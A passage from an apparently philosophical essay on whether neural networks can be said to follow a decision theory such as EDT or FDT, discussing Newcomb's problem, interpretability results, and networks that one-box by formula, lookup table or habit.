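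Results from Méloux and colleagues suggest that even this might leave more than one description. In a network trained only on Newcomb's problem, the same internal states could fit both EDT's hypotheticals and FDT's. Training the network on problems where the two theories disagree should help, just as extra tasks reduced the number of descriptions in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

In principle, Sun and Toneva's procedure could compare two networks at this level. The tester would allow variants that change anything except how a network represents the world and constructs hypotheticals. But to make these variants, the tester would need to know which parts of the network do those two things, and the procedure was attractive because it didn't require knowing how the networks work.

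### Networks that construct no hypotheticals

The proposal works less well for networks that neither construct hypotheticals nor simply look up their choices. One example is the network that takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above ½ + 500/*M*, for a prize of *M* dollars. It never gives either action a value, so under the proposal it has no decision theory.

That seems too strict, because the network's formula is only a rearrangement of A's comparison of the two actions. It is hard to believe that a few lines of algebra can leave the network without a decision theory.

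We could relax the proposal to require only that a network's choices respond to changes in its beliefs as if it had constructed hypotheticals. The network with the rearranged formula, which seems to belong but fails the strict version, would then pass. But so would the version of B that registers the prize and the accuracy separately and uses them to look up an entry in its table.

One possible compromise is to ask whether the network calculates its choice from the quantities that matter under the theory, even if it doesn't give each action a value. This test includes the rearranged formula and excludes the table. It doesn't always identify a single theory, because followers of EDT and FDT would use the same formula in these versions of Newcomb's problem. It also depends on a distinction between calculating and looking up, and one can gradually turn into the other, as the chain from the tree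 to the table shows.

The strict version also groups very different systems together. A person who one-boxes out of habit, having worked out long ago that EDT recommends it, constructs no hypotheticals now. Neither does someone who picked up the habit by tossing a coin, or a network that learned to one-box because its training reward was the money it won from an accurate predictor. To distinguish these cases, we would have to look at how each system acquired its habit, which a description of its present computation need not include at any level.
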